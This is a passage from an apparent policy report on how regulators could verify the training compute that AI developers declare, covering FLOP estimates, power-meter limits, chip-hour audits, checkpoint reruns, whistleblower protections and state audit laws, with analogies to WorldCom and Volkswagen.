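lowest estimate: $20 million ÷ $3 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.30 ≈ 7 × 10^24 FLOP

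highest estimate: $50 million ÷ $1.50 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.50 ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

This supports Anthropic's statement that the model was below 10^26, but it cannot show whether the model passed the EU threshold of 10^25.

McCandlish's statement also provided a rare test of an estimate based on model size. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models each took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he concluded that several of them had probably used less than 10^26, and changed his assumptions:

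| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used for each token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Compute (6 × parameters × tokens) | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

Together, the two changes cut the estimate to about a quarter, though neither looks large on its own. Developers rarely release true figures, so nobody can work out how large such errors usually are. Nesov's revision suggests that a careful estimate for a secretive company can easily be wrong by a factor of three or four.

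Nesov adjusted his estimate to fit what the company said. That was sensible, but his estimate could not then have served as a check on the company. Fisheries scientists were in a much better position with southern bluefin tuna, because Tokyo's market published how much it sold.

### From electricity to maximum compute

An inspector who can read a site's electricity meter can calculate the most computing the site could have done. Suppose a site draws a steady 100 MW for 90 days. The least efficient data centre in the previous section's comparison used 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and the most efficient used 0.84.

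| | At 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent | At 0.84 kW |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 47,600 | 119,000 |
| Compute if every chip ran at its peak | 3.7 × 10^26 | 9.3 × 10^26 |
| Compute at realistic utilisation | 1.1 × 10^26 (30%) | 4.6 × 10^26 (50%) |

The theoretical maximum is therefore 9.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the realistic range is 1.1 to 4.6 × 10^26. Chips can do about twice as many operations per second with less precise numbers, so an inspector who does not know the number format would have to double the maximum. A list of the installed chips and the number format used would remove most of the uncertainty, leaving mainly utilisation, which varies by a factor of 1.7.

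However, a maximum can only expose an overstated figure, and a developer trying to avoid a rule will understate its compute. Suppose the developer says it trained one model at this site with 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is between 13% and 56% of what the site could realistically have done. The developer might have used the rest to answer customers' questions or to carry out a second, unreported half of the same training run.

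### Why a check needs the whole account

To find out, the inspector has to ask what every chip was doing. A site with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours to account for over 90 days. In this example, the developer records 37 million chip-hours of training as research:

| Use | True chip-hours (millions) | Declared chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 80 | 43 |
| Research | 50 | 87 |
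| Serving customers | 70 | 70 |
| Idle | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 216 | 216 |

At 40% utilisation, the training run used about 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the American threshold, but the declared figure is 6.2 × 10^25. The electricity readings, chip count and suppliers' invoices are all consistent with the false account, because it gives the correct total compute and misstates only the share used for training. WorldCom hid its costs in the same way, by recording operating expenses as capital spending.

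A full account of compute use still helps, because the developer has to give the compute it is hiding a false label that somebody can investigate. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job with its owner, chip type, time, code and data. They would then publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, which an outside auditor would verify. They would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute.

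In the table above, 37 million of the 87 million "research" chip-hours are false. A sample of five projects drawn this way would include a false one about 94% of the time, although the auditor would still have to recognise it as false. The sample must also come from a complete list. Arthur Andersen sampled WorldCom's construction projects, but the false entries had never been on the project list.

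Dean and Larsen designed their scheme to verify a slowdown in AI research, so its categories differ from those in the compute laws. They think the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that error applied to all the chip-hours at the example site, 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP could go undetected, nearly twice the EU threshold. The scheme would therefore be better at verifying how a company divides its computing than at finding one moderately large run.

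Cloud companies could provide a second set of records. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates their billing data as ready to use, because the companies already record chip-hours, chip types and power draw. But one cloud company's records do not cover a developer's own data centres or the compute it rents from other companies.

These suppliers may not be fully independent either. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that the firms that sell Anthropic computing power also help finance it and distribute its models. Anthropic did not include its contracts for computing power in the share-sale documents it filed in October. Still, a cloud company would be taking a serious legal risk if it falsified an invoice, so its records would be much better evidence than the developer's estimate.

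### Utilisation and the limits of a run

Part of a compute report depends on judgement, as LIBOR submissions did. Ten million chip-hours come to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 35% utilisation, which is over the EU threshold, but only 1.8 × 10^24 at 5%. Epoch AI's ranges include 35% for pretraining and 5% for reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore report a much lower total by overstating the share of chip-hours spent on reinforcement learning.

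Developers also have to judge where a training run begins and ends. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more. Nesov suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic often continue training an existing model rather than start again. If so, a developer that counted only the compute added since its last release could report a small fraction of what went into the model.

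Logs made during training would leave less room for judgement. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters that track floating-point operations, according to Ansari, but these were designed for debugging. Anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest form of metering against a determined cheat.

The developer's own working records may be more useful. Soviet whaling fleets kept largely true catch figures at home because scientists and planners needed them. AI engineers need to know their chips' real utilisation, since wasted time on 20,000 chips is expensive. An investigator who found the real utilisation figure in an internal message and a lower one in the official report would have the kind of evidence that exposed Barclays.

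### Checks that a developer can prepare for

Volkswagen's cars passed the official tests because their software detected when they were being tested. A developer could do something similar if inspectors announced which week they would measure utilisation. It could run inefficient code that week, and the inspectors would underestimate the compute it used in every other week.

Some proposed checks share this weakness. MIRI's *Summary* of ways to verify AI agreements suggests giving inspectors sample jobs so they can learn what power use and network traffic look like during harmless work. If the developer chooses the samples, it can choose misleading ones.

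Software that recognises AI training from such signals has reached 95% accuracy across ten model designs, according to Ansari. But nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work, and no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detection from power use alone. Like a car's emissions reading in a laboratory, the 95% figure may not hold outside test conditions.

Inspectors can make this kind of cheating harder by recording continuously, or by choosing what to examine only after the developer has handed over its records.

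### Rerunning samples of a training run

One way to use such records is to repeat parts of the training. Baker and colleagues and MIRI both describe versions of this idea. It could work like this:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's parameters, and keeps the code and data used between checkpoints. It gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each file, so that it cannot change the files later without the inspector noticing.
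2. After the run, the inspector picks some of the intervals between checkpoints at random.
3. A computer cluster that both sides trust loads the first checkpoint of each interval, repeats the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Small differences are normal because chips round numbers differently.

Suppose a training run has 1,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 50 of them. An inspector who reran 50 at random would have about a 93% chance of picking at least one false interval. The reruns would take 5% of the original compute. For a run that used 20,000 chips for 90 days, the trusted cluster would need 1,000 similar chips for the same period.

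If the results match, the inspector has strong evidence that the declared code and data turn one checkpoint into the next. The inspector can also count the operations directly instead of accepting the developer's estimate of utilisation. Rerunning the first interval would help show that the model did not start from an earlier model the developer had concealed.

Rerunning cannot reveal a run that the developer left out. A developer could secretly train a large model, use it to write training data for a smaller one and declare only the smaller run. Every interval of the declared run would match. The EU rules let developers exclude the parent model's compute in distillation, so this might be legal, but an international agreement could forbid it. Baker and colleagues list testing for deceptive code and data as an unsolved problem.

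For this reason, Baker and colleagues would combine rerunning with a check that all the declared computing adds up to what a site's power meters imply. Rerunning can show that a declared job is what the developer says it is, and the meter check can show that some computing is missing from the declaration.

Much of this does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues say the scheme still needs trusted clusters, suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and better models of how much power a given job should use. Ansari puts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature tools, and cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more years to be in enough chips.

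A national regulator could probably start sooner than a treaty body, because it can demand documents and question staff. MIRI notes that domestic companies tend to be less willing to break the law than rival states are. That may be true on average, but Volkswagen and WorldCom both broke the law, which is a good reason not to rely on it.

### Employees who report and auditors who check

The engineers who schedule training jobs could expose a false figure without new hardware. Whether the law protects them depends on where they work and what they report.

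The specific protection in California's AI law probably does not cover most of these engineers, so they would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also give the safety staff whom the AI law does protect an anonymous internal channel for reports and regular updates on what happens to them.

The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors and former staff who reasonably believe that what they report is true, and lets them go straight to the authorities. This protection is broader than California's specific one and would be well suited to reports of a false compute notice. But many of the engineers who schedule the largest runs probably work in the United States, where European employment law would do little to protect them.

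The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law or serious dangers connected with AI. A false compute figure might not qualify by itself, because an order in January 2025 revoked the earlier federal order that had required developers to report large training runs. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

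State governments are also starting to require outside checks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose evidence, while giving public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. In November 2026 state officials recommended going further by requiring independent testing during training, development and deployment. California has also passed laws to set up independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

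Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These audits will help verify compute only if the auditors can see the full record of chip use. WorldCom's auditor, Andersen, never got access to the ledger that contained the false entries.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic while studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A compute auditor would probably face similar demands to withhold evidence, and could satisfy many of them by giving the full records to the regulator and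 publishing only the total and its margin of error.
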